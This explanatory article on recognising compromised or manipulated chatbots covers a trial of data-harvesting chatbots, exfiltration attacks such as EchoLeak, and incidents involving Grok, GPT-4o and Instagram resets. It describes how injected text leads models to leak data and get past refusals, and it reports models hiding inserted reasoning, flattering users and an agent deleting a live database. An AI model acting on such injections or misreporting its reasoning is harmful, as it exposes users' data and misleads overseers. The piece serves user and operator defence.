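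*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examined an agent running on a model that an attacker had already tampered with. The agent asked follow-up questions designed to build a ten-item profile of the user over several turns, including name, age, email address and location. The simulated user was told to answer, so the paper treats its result as an upper bound.

All of these were experiments, and the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues found no injections of this kind on public pages.

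### What people tell a chatbot that asks

The best evidence on how people respond comes from a randomised trial, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned each of 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, built by combining four sets of instructions with three models. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. They chose what to discuss with it, then answered questions about privacy and trust. Afterwards they learned the study's full purpose and could withdraw their data.

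One set of instructions produced an ordinary, benign chatbot. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal information, each in a different way.

| Chatbot | What its instructions told it to do | Amount disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Least, mostly close to zero | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal data in every exchange | Most, level with User-benefits | High | 16 |
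| User-benefits | Help with the request, then ask for personal data | Most, level with Direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, show empathy, share short stories and promise confidentiality while asking | More than Benign, less than the other two | Lowest of the three malicious chatbots | 4 |

The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected more data than the reciprocal ones, although the study's abstract describes the reciprocal approach as the most effective. The reciprocal chatbots' advantage was that people were less wary of them and lied to them less. Participants trusted them about as much as the benign chatbots and were equally unlikely to report giving false information. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false data, mostly by comparing answers with participants' records on Prolific, the site that had recruited them. Of those 40 people, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits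 chatbot.

Participants expressed discomfort at the questions in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% of those with the user-benefits chatbots. One compared the experience to an interrogation, and another gave a made-up name "for safety reasons". The researchers recorded no such discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, though a few people found the chatbots' stories inauthentic. One told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and didn't need the information.

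Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. The trial is therefore strong evidence that people will share facts that come up in small talk, but weak evidence that they would type in a password or a full card number.

More than 90% of participants disclosed something to the malicious chatbots. The researchers showed 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Twelve of them (24%) provided any, and all three who completed every field gave false information. The form had a clear option to continue without sharing, so the gap may partly reflect how easy it was to decline. For the detailed comparison, the researchers chose the two chatbots that had been best at getting information. Participants answered 84% of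 one chatbot's personal questions and 88% of the other's.

King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press release about the trial, says that malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information than benign ones did. The ratio is this large partly because people told the benign chatbots so little.

The trial's chatbots were deliberately given malicious system prompts, so the closest real cases are a fake chatbot and one whose system prompt an attacker has changed. The results don't show how often an injection in a web page would make a chatbot ask for personal information. But users usually can't see where a request came from, so the findings about how people respond should largely apply to injections too.

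The study could overstate or understate how much people would disclose elsewhere. Participants were paid, talked to the chatbot only once and may have trusted the university running the study, but people might answer more readily on the website of a bank they have used for years. The three models were also older and smaller than today's leading ones. The largest collected the most information, and participants didn't rate it as riskier than the others.

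The result for the reciprocal chatbots is the most worrying for someone trying to spot an attack. An abrupt question can make users uneasy, which helps protect them, but a kind and relevant question may not. Judging a request by what the recipient could do with the answer is safer than relying on unease.

### When the chatbot asks again

A repeated request is weak evidence of a compromise. A long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can process, and if the software drops the earliest messages, the chatbot may ask for an order number it has already received. Other chatbots collect answers for a form and repeat a question until the answer fits the required format, so a missing digit in a phone number can make them ask again.

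The user can learn more from what the chatbot does after she answers or refuses. A chatbot that has lost the order number should return to the delivery problem once it has the number again. One that is collecting personal details will probably keep asking for the same detail. The injected Bing Chat could come back to the user's name later in the conversation, and it used what it had learned to make its requests more persuasive. In the trial, some direct chatbots asked where a participant lived, then pressed for the specific city or area.

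A request is more suspicious if it returns in a new form after a refusal or becomes more detailed than the task requires, but none of these studies measured how well users could tell an attack from a fault by these signs. Asking the chatbot why it needs the information won't settle the question, just as asking it to explain a planted recommendation wouldn't.

A chatbot that asks for personal data only once may still be compromised. In the trial, the smallest model typically asked in the first two or three exchanges, then often went back to answering questions normally. Some attacks involve no request. *Think Twice Before Clicking Links That Open AI Chats* (Volvoikar, 2026) advises users to close the session if a chatbot suddenly asks for personal information, but it also describes a flaw that let an attacker obtain details Microsoft's Copilot already had.

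### Four requests from a delivery chatbot

Suppose a customer waiting for a parcel opens the chat on the delivery company's website. If the chatbot asks for her order number, postcode, full card number and finally a one-time code that has just arrived on her phone, she should stop answering when it asks for the card number.

Asking for the order number is reasonable because the chatbot needs it to find the parcel. The company already has the number, and it is little use to a thief on its own. Asking for the postcode lets the chatbot check the customer's answer against the delivery address, but this is a weak identity check because anyone who sees the parcel's label may know both details. It may be enough for telling her when the parcel will arrive, but changing the delivery address should require a stronger check, such as signing in to her account.

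The full card number is different because a thief could use it to spend her money, and the company doesn't need it to locate a parcel. If staff have to match a payment to an order, the last four digits are usually enough. If there is a genuine charge for customs or a second delivery attempt, she can pay it through the company's app or normal payment page. If she typed the number into the chat, it would enter the model's context, where an injected instruction could make the model misuse it, and it might remain in the stored conversation. The same applies to the card's security code.

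Kaspersky lists requests for information unrelated to the task as a red flag, but a request for a card number could seem relevant if the chatbot has just mentioned an unpaid delivery fee. Kaspersky's simpler advice not to paste passwords or financial details into AI chat windows would cover this case.

If a chatbot asks for a one-time code, someone may already be trying to use the customer's card. Banks often send these codes to confirm online payments, and other services send them when somebody signs in or resets a password. Whoever enters the code can complete that action. The code usually expires within minutes, so a thief needs it quickly, and a customer who is already in a chat may hand it over without reading the message it came in.

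A message containing a code often names the company and the code's purpose. If it mentions a payment the customer isn't making, she should keep the code to herself and call her bank. Some codes are meant to be shared. For example, a support service may send one to confirm that a customer controls the phone number on her account, and a courier may issue one for her to give the driver at the door. But she shouldn't share a code for a payment, a sign-in or a password reset in a delivery chat. If the message is unclear, she can leave the chat and sign in to her account.

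A user can refuse to give a chatbot her card number, and continue somewhere safer, without working out why it asked. The chatbot might be compromised, a fraudster might have built it, or the company might have designed its payment process badly.

### What a genuine identity check needs

A company can often check a customer's identity by comparing her answers with its records. A shop might ask for an order number and postcode, while a bank or pharmacy might also ask for a date of birth. Personal facts are poor proof of identity because other people may know them, so a company that needs more certainty can ask the customer to sign in.

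A customer's password belongs on the sign-in page, where the account system can check it without showing it to the chatbot. A card PIN is for equipment such as cash machines and payment terminals, and a delivery company has no use for it in a chat. Some services need a photo of an identity document, for example to open a financial account. The customer can start that process from her account and upload the document there, even if a chatbot first told her about it.

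Checking the web address helps expose a fake site, but it can't rule out a compromised chatbot, which may be running on the company's real one. The customer needs to reach the company in a way that doesn't depend on anything in the chat, such as through its app, a saved bookmark, or the phone number on her card, a bill or the original order confirmation. A link or phone number from the chatbot isn't a separate check, because an attacker may have supplied it, as Permiso did with the link in its fake security notice.

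She should then check the reason for the request. If the chatbot says that a delivery fee is due, she can check the order page or ask a member of staff. Asking only whether the company has a chatbot isn't enough, because someone may have tampered with the real one. If the fee is real, she can pay it on the order page or through staff. If it isn't, she should tell the company what the chatbot asked for, because other customers may be getting the same request.

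## Odd behaviour, and how to tell an injected answer from an ordinary fault

The rest of Kaspersky's red flags are unrequested suggestions, sudden changes of tone and answers that stop making sense. Users also report chatbots that switch language or use a tool for no clear reason, and some find a prompt in the conversation that they didn't type. All of these can have ordinary causes as well as malicious ones.

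| What the user sees | Ordinary causes | How an attack could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change of tone | A model update, an edit to the system prompt, or the loss of early messages that set the tone | Injected text tells the model to write differently |
| A switch of language | The chatbot has just read a page or file in that language | An injected instruction to switch, or one written in that language |
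| Nonsense | A software bug, or a conversation that has grown too long | An injection meant to disrupt AI systems |
| A task nobody requested | A misread request, an old instruction still in the conversation, or a new feature | An instruction in a page, a file or the memory |
| An unexplained tool action | The model chooses the wrong tool or makes a mistake with the right one | An injected instruction to search, send or delete something |
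| A prompt the user didn't type | A browser command or suggested-question button wrote it, or someone else uses the account | A link with a prewritten request, or a thief in the account |

Some odd answers are inventions, and these go well beyond wrong web addresses. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), the software developer Willison described chatbots making up the entire content of a web page from its address. A user who opens the page and finds nothing like the summary may suspect hidden text. Many chatbots can now open pages, but they may still invent the content when a page fails to load.

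Long conversations cause other errors. Some software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary that the model writes, a step called compaction. Any mistake in the summary stays in the context. Such a mistake can resemble an attack. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 on "self-generated prompt injections" in these summaries.

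An ordinary bug can look exactly like a sign of compromise. In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok sent people gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. According to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, xAI called it a temporary bug and has since fixed it. In other cases, users provoked the behaviour. When Grok posted racist remarks in March 2026, it was replying to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Someone who sees only a screenshot of the reply can't tell what led to it.

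A harmful tool action can also happen without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that some people doubted parts of the story and others asked why the agent could change the database at all. He treats the deletion as the agent's mistake.

### Three sudden changes in 2025

In April 2025 ChatGPT became much more flattering after OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to training. In one stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,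 which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It didn't announce the update, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. On the night of Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began switching back to the earlier model, which took about a day. A regular user could have noticed several changes of tone within a week, all caused by OpenAI itself.

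Grok's behaviour was stranger the following month. On 14 May it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, including questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes part of xAI's statement, in which the company said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An xAI employee made the change, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports the company's admission that the change bypassed its review process.

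If xAI's account is right, Grok was compromised, because an insider took control of the system prompt without the operator's permission. But the public has only xAI's word that nobody authorised the edit, and the company had an interest in saying so. xAI had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok stopped using sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

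CNBC's reporters got similar answers from Grok on several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), so one user's poisoned memory was an unlikely cause. Newsday reported that the computer scientist Golbeck called the answers clearly "hard-coded" because they kept making nearly identical points, while a chatbot's output normally varies. These similarities are good evidence of a shared instruction, but they don't show who wrote it.

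In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and this time xAI blamed its own update. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI found the harmful lines through ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. These included instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

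Other explanations circulated before xAI's statement. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That can't be the whole explanation, because Engadget found that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an edit from the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing fits the 7 July update better, but the earlier edit may have contributed.

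All these explanations point to the operator's own decisions or mistakes, so the July episode was a fault and not a compromise. It still partly resembled an indirect injection because, by xAI's account, the old instructions made Grok echo extremist posts already in a thread. One person's text could therefore shape the reply to someone else, even though nobody in the thread had written an instruction for the model.

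A user who gets a bizarre answer can search for other reports of it. If many people see the same thing on the same day, the cause is probably the system prompt, the model or shared software rather than a page her chatbot read. An investigator needs the operator's records to find out whether someone had permission to make the change.

### How much an odd link proves

A sign that appears in, say, half of all attacks can still be weak evidence, because ordinary sessions greatly outnumber injected ones.

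Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is injected, meaning that the model follows an attacker's text, and that an odd link appears in 50% of injected sessions and 2% of ordinary ones. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are injected, and 50 of those have an odd link. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and 1,998 of those have one. If a user sees an odd link, the chance that her session is injected is therefore 50 in 2,048, or about 2.4%.

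Suppose the chatbot also asks for a one-time code, which happens in 50% of injected sessions and 1% of ordinary ones. If the two signs are independent, 25 of the 50 injected sessions with an odd link also include the request, as do about 20 of the 1,998 ordinary ones. The chance that a session with both signs is injected is therefore 25 in 45, or about 56%.

The same calculation works with odds. The starting odds of injection are 1 to 999. The link is 25 times more likely under injection, and the request is 50 times more likely, so the odds become 1 × 25 × 50 to 999, or 1,250 to 999.

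Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. An ordinary session with an odd link must be no more likely than other ordinary sessions to ask for a code, and the same must hold among injected sessions. A single fault can easily break this independence. Suppose a badly designed payment feature causes both signs, so that 20% of the ordinary sessions with an odd link also ask for a code. About 400 ordinary sessions would then show both signs, against 25 injected ones, so a session with both signs would have only about a 6% chance of being injected.

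The GPT-4o update is an example of this problem. Its flattery and its encouragement to act on impulse came from the same change in training, but a user might have counted them as two separate signs. Signs can also depend on each other within an attack. An attacker who wants to promote a product has no reason to ask for a code, so promotion and requests for a code would rarely appear together in that kind of attack.

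The chance that an odd answer was injected also depends on how common successful injections are. In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection, and models followed 3.9% of the injections they read as plain text. That is roughly one successful injection for every 3 million random pages a chatbot summarises. At that rate, even the two independent signs in the example would raise the chance of injection to only about 0.04%. The real rate is probably higher, because the survey's count was a minimum, and higher still for a chatbot that reads a mailbox criminals want to get into.

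### What the chatbot had just read

The initial likelihood of an injection depends on what enters the chatbot's context, so a user who notices something odd should work out what outside text it read just before, including any saved memories. The text may have arrived during an earlier task, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues. It might also be a prompt the user pasted in herself, since Microsoft warns that attackers trick people into pasting prompts that alter an assistant's memory. If the chatbot has read nothing from outside and has no memory, an indirect injection is very unlikely.

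The next thing to check is whether the odd behaviour matches what that text says. If a chatbot behaves normally for ten messages, reads a page and then recommends a product the page mentions, the page is a likely cause. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because a very long page can push earlier messages out of the context, and the chatbot may then lose track of the conversation without any injection.

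It also helps to ask who gains from an odd answer. Someone profits from a link to a shop or a request for a one-time code, while gibberish seems to benefit nobody. But an oddity without an obvious beneficiary may still come from an attack, because the largest group of injections in the web survey was meant to disrupt AI systems. An obvious beneficiary doesn't prove an attack either. Many people suspected Musk in May 2025 because he had promoted the same claims about South Africa, but that didn't establish who had edited the prompt.

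Permiso's fake security notice would have raised suspicion on all three points. For the Peloton suggestion, the answer to the last question might be Peloton, but no outside text explained the suggestion.

Researchers apply similar criteria when they have a complete record of an agent's reasoning and actions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, uses a language model to judge each test. The model is told to count an agent as compromised if the agent treats injected instructions as part of its task or adopts an attacker's goal, but not if it makes an innocent mistake or notices a suspicious instruction and rejects it. A chatbot that suddenly warns about hidden text in a document may therefore be working properly.

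However, a warning doesn't guarantee that the chatbot resisted the injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) has a separate category for agents that recognise the risk in their reasoning but fail to defend against it, including those that carry out the injected task.

### Testing a suspect page

An operator can find out whether a page causes the behaviour by running the same question with and without it.

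1. Save the exact text the chatbot received, the user's question, and the model's version and settings.
2. Set up an isolated copy of the chatbot with no memory, connectors or real credentials.
3. Write down what will count as the odd behaviour.
4. Ask the question in 20 fresh sessions, ten with the page and ten without it. A harmless page of similar length in the second ten helps rule out length as the cause.
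5. Count the odd answers, ideally with someone who doesn't know which group each came from.

Suppose the oddity appears in nine of the ten sessions with the page and in none of the ten without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the page made no difference. Nine odd answers can be distributed among 20 sessions in 167,960 ways. Ten of those ways put all nine in the group with the page, and another ten put all nine in the other group. The probability (the p-value) is therefore 20 in 167,960, or about 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the page matters.

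Two odd answers in ten sessions with the page, against none in ten without it, is weak evidence that the page caused them. By chance alone, both would fall in the same group in 90 of the 190 possible arrangements, which gives a p-value of about 0.47. With ten sessions in each group and no odd answers without the page, there would have to be at least five with it to bring the p-value below 0.05, a common threshold.

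A weak result doesn't show that the page is safe. If an injection works in 3.9% of attempts, an operator who runs ten sessions with the page has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work. The operator would need about 76 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Other results can help locate the cause.

| With the page | Without it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Something in the page causes the oddity |
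| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The system prompt, the model or shared software is responsible |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Memory, a connector, the earlier conversation, a changed page or a rare event |
| 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The operator needs to run more sessions |

The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt would probably have affected both groups, since Grok gave the odd replies to all kinds of questions. If neither group shows the behaviour, the operator can repeat the test with a copy of the user's memory, which the basic version deliberately leaves out.

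Even a very small p-value doesn't show that the page is malicious. A chatbot may start answering in French because it has read a harmless French page. To find the cause, the operator can remove one passage at a time and rerun the test, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, automated a related method. Their system makes a model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers, then matches each one to a part of the context. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the system either alerts the user or hides the passage and runs the model again. On a set of web tasks, this reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 100% to 8.5%. An ordinary user can't apply the method because it requires control over how the model's reasoning begins. The team also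 tested it on only two openly available models.

The simpler comparison is also a job for operators. A user can't normally see the system prompt or the exact text the chatbot retrieved, and she may not know which version of the model answered her. She would also have to give a possibly hostile page repeatedly to a chatbot that may have access to her email. An operator can run the comparison in an isolated system that holds no data worth stealing.

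The operator should test the saved text, because the live page may differ from what the chatbot read. The page's owner may have removed the injection, or the site may show it only to certain AI visitors. Testing the live page could then reveal nothing and lead the operator to blame an ordinary fault. Someone might also have added an injection after the incident, which could lead the operator to blame the page wrongly. The chatbot can change too. CNBC reproduced Grok's behaviour on Wednesday, but on Thursday the same question got a different answer.

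### Asking the chatbot why it did it

Microsoft tells users to question the assistant about a recommendation because its answer can help show whether the recommendation rests on sound reasoning or injected instructions. This advice is useful only if models can explain their own answers reliably. Kaspersky tells users to close the session and not to troubleshoot in the same conversation, because the risk continues for as long as they stay in a compromised session.

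Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers chose 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item. For example, more than 99% of lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century included Einstein. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. The sentence gave either an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name in propaganda. The expected item then appeared in only 7–44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

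When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often hid the inserted reason. The table shows how often they disclosed it.

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In many of the other replies, the models made up respectable explanations, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used a strict definition of disclosure and appear to have included answers that still contained the expected item and so had no omission to explain.

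The experiment also differs from a real injection because the researchers wrote directly into the model's reasoning. Text elsewhere in the context can steer answers too. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints added to questions changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. But models may be more likely to disclose the influence of text they can attribute to somebody else. When Hao and colleagues put the same kind of instruction in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. This result gives some support to Microsoft's advice for planted memories and prewritten prompts, but it comes from a small case study.

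Some models also report injections without being asked. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers had AI agents attack a test server and planted text on it asking the agents to identify themselves. All 21 agents that read the text called it a prompt injection while working and told their operator. However, the researchers had copied the wording from a well-known benchmark, and agents on a hacking task may be especially alert to traps. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found less consistent behaviour when documents contained instructions to save false memories. Anthropic's Claude either refused and explained why, or complied immediately. Kimi and GPT models considered the injection in their reasoning but didn't mention it to the user.

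Grok's answers in May 2025 show how misleading a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour can be. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported one of its replies as an admission. Grok gave CNBC much the same answer, but based it partly on press reports and posts on X, so it may only have been repeating what others suspected. By the next morning, it was denying that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea of "white genocide". It then gave the news site Mediaite a detailed technical account, published in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025). Grok attributed its behaviour to a training update that had given the topic too much weight, whereas xAI blamed an edited prompt. When X briefly suspended Grok's account that August, Gizmodo collected several conflicting explanations from Grok, including a denial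 that the suspension had happened.

An admission is still more useful than a denial, because the user can check a page or saved memory that the chatbot says it followed, but she learns almost nothing if it says that nothing influenced it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* makes the similar point that chatbots often misjudge their own confidence, but one that admits to low confidence probably shouldn't be trusted on that question.

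Asking is also risky because the injected text is still in the context and may lead the model to respond with another tool action or a dangerous link. Goedecke, writing about ordinary mistakes, considers pressing a model to confess a "really bad idea" for a different reason.

Kaspersky's advice is safer for a chatbot that can send messages, change files or read private data. The user can copy the strange answer and the addresses of any pages the chatbot read, then leave the chat. Microsoft's advice suits the narrower case of a dubious product recommendation from an assistant that can't take actions. In that case, the user should look up any references with her own search instead of following the chatbot's links.

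## Compromises that show the user nothing

Every check so far starts from something odd in the conversation. Some compromises leave the conversation looking normal, either because the attacker takes data without changing the answer or because the victim never used the chatbot.

A normal conversation is therefore weak evidence of safety. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 sessions were injected, and 50 of those were among the 97,952 sessions without an odd link. A user who sees no odd link can lower her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 0.05%. If the attacker tries to stay unnoticed and only five of the 100 injected sessions contain an odd link, her estimate falls only to 0.097%.

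### How data can leave while the chatbot answers

When a browser or chatbot opens a web page, it sends the page's address to a server, which usually keeps a record of it. The address can include extra information, such as search terms. If an injected instruction makes a chatbot open an address on the attacker's server with the user's date of birth added, the attacker can read the date in the server's records. This works whatever page the server returns, and the chatbot can still answer the user's question. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means sending data out to someone who shouldn't have it.

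The user doesn't have to answer a question or click a link, but the attack can only take what the chatbot can already read, such as the conversation, saved memories or a connected mailbox.

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* tested this on ChatGPT, the only chatbot it covered. The first of its two experiments, on ChatGPT 5.3, measured how often text on a web page could take over a request to summarise the page. Injections worded in a new way worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), compared with 4 of 136 (3%) for an older method. These figures count hijacked tasks, not leaks. The older method did about as well as the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected from real websites. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but it suggests a carefully designed injection could do much better than those now on the public web.

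In the second experiment, on ChatGPT 5.2, the researchers attempted an actual leak. They stored an invented birthday in the chatbot's memory as the private fact and had ChatGPT summarise a page they had prepared. Their server's log for 3 February 2026 recorded three requests. ChatGPT opened the prepared page at 11:25:50 and a page of further instructions one second later. At 11:25:55 it requested an address that contained the birthday in plain text, so even a user who noticed something wrong would have had only five seconds to react.

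The requests came from ChatGPT's browsing tool on Microsoft's cloud network, so security software on the user's computer could not have blocked them.

The study gives no success rate for the full attack, so it shows that such a leak can happen but not how often. The attack was designed to leave the summary looking normal, but the study doesn't describe the answer the user received or report whether it looked normal. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing how the user would word the request. They ran everything in Korean and noticed that small differences in tone could affect the outcome.

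The researchers didn't test any defences. The only obstacle they describe is that commercial chatbots often refuse a plain instruction to put personal data in a web address, so the attack needed an extra step to get past the refusal. They recommend firm rules on where private data may go, so that protection doesn't depend on the model refusing. They also suggest showing users any hidden text on a page before the chatbot reads it.

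### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is the best-known case of silent exfiltration from a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email and work files, and made it public in June 2025. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If she later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval system could place that email in the context alongside confidential documents. The instructions made Copilot put some of the confidential material into the address of an image, and her browser sent the address out when it tried to load the image.

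Permiso's tracking image worked in a similar way but revealed only technical details, while EchoLeak could reveal whatever Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft had filters to catch injected instructions and remove outside links, but the researchers got past them.

EchoLeak is often called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything in it, but she had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Reprompt, a later attack on the consumer version of Copilot, needed one click but could continue after the user closed the chat.

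Some attackers bypass the model. In 2018, criminals stole card details from Ticketmaster customers by altering the code of a chatbot on its website. The security company Tenable says on its page *New to Chatbots?* that Sears and Delta also had payment data stolen that year through a chatbot service they used. In 2025, thieves who stole access tokens from the Drift chatbot could copy companies' customer records without sending the chatbot a message.

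### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, thousands of people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts because of a chatbot's conversations with someone else. Meta's AI support assistant could email a password reset link to people who were locked out of their accounts. Meta admitted in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, that the system had not properly checked whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account. An attacker could therefore have the link for a stranger's account sent to his own email address.

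The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, relied on the hackers' own description of their method. TechCrunch later verified that a reset code had reached a mailbox an attacker controlled, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026).

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. If so, this was not a prompt injection, and nobody had to trick the model. However, Meta has an interest in describing the failure as an ordinary bug, and much of the press reported that hackers had tricked a chatbot. The difference affects the repair, because training the model to detect manipulation would not have replaced the missing check.

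The takeovers made the news in the first days of June, but the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, more than six weeks later. It lists 20,225 people as affected. The true number may be smaller, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, because some of the people who reset a password through the tool and then signed in may have been the accounts' real owners.

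Reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cited security researchers who said it did not. Meta wrote in a letter a few days later that the attackers could sign in only to accounts whose owners had not turned it on. Meta's version is probably more reliable because the company has the login records, though no outside investigator has published a check of it.

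It is also unclear exactly when the attacks stopped. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. A spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the flaw. But on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and hackers claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed then.

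The owners had no suspicious chat to examine, but some saw signs in their accounts. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said her password changed without her knowledge, she received several reset attempts in a day, and the app kept logging her out. NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* (2026) quotes her post. Such signs help only if someone is watching the account. The Obama White House's archived account had not posted since 2017, and the public sign of its takeover was a new post with pro-Iranian content.

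Meta notified the people affected on 19 June, according to Maine's record, almost three weeks after it discovered the breach. Some may have learned sooner, because Instagram had reportedly begun sending password-reset notifications in the first week of June, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back. The Swedish business site Dagens PS has since reported, in *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, that Meta plans to offer the same function in more countries.

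### Phishing from a company's real address

A customer-service chatbot can also harm someone outside the conversation by emailing them. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) gives more detail on the tests mentioned earlier, in which De Ceukelaire made chatbots send phishing messages. One of the chatbots let customers continue a conversation by email and identified them by the sender's address, which can be forged. De Ceukelaire posed as a customer and got the chatbot to send that customer a phishing message from the company's support address.

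Checking the sender's address, a common way to spot phishing, doesn't help here because the company's own system sent the message. Recipients may never have used the chatbot and have no reason to connect the email with it. They should treat any link in the email with the same caution as a link in a chat.

Some of the chatbots could also look up customers' accounts. In certain cases, De Ceukelaire could pose as a customer and receive that person's private information. The customer would not have been part of the conversation, and reading a record doesn't necessarily leave a change she could notice later.

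Having an employee approve the chatbot's actions doesn't always solve the problem, because the employee may not see what the chatbot has read. In one demonstration, the employee saw an ordinary password reset request while the chatbot received different text from the same email. In another, a forged message made it look as if a colleague had already approved a $4,200 refund.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the companies or say how many chatbots De Ceukelaire tested, so readers can't tell from their article how common these flaws are. The $50,000 in bounties suggests that companies took at least some of them seriously. The article reports no criminal use of the methods, but criminals have exploited a similar weakness in ordinary support software. Krebs on Security's *Email Bombs Exploit Lax Authentication in Zendesk* (2025) describes attackers who flooded people's inboxes with messages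 in the names of companies that used Zendesk, a customer-support system. The companies had sent automatic replies without checking that each request came from the owner of the email address.

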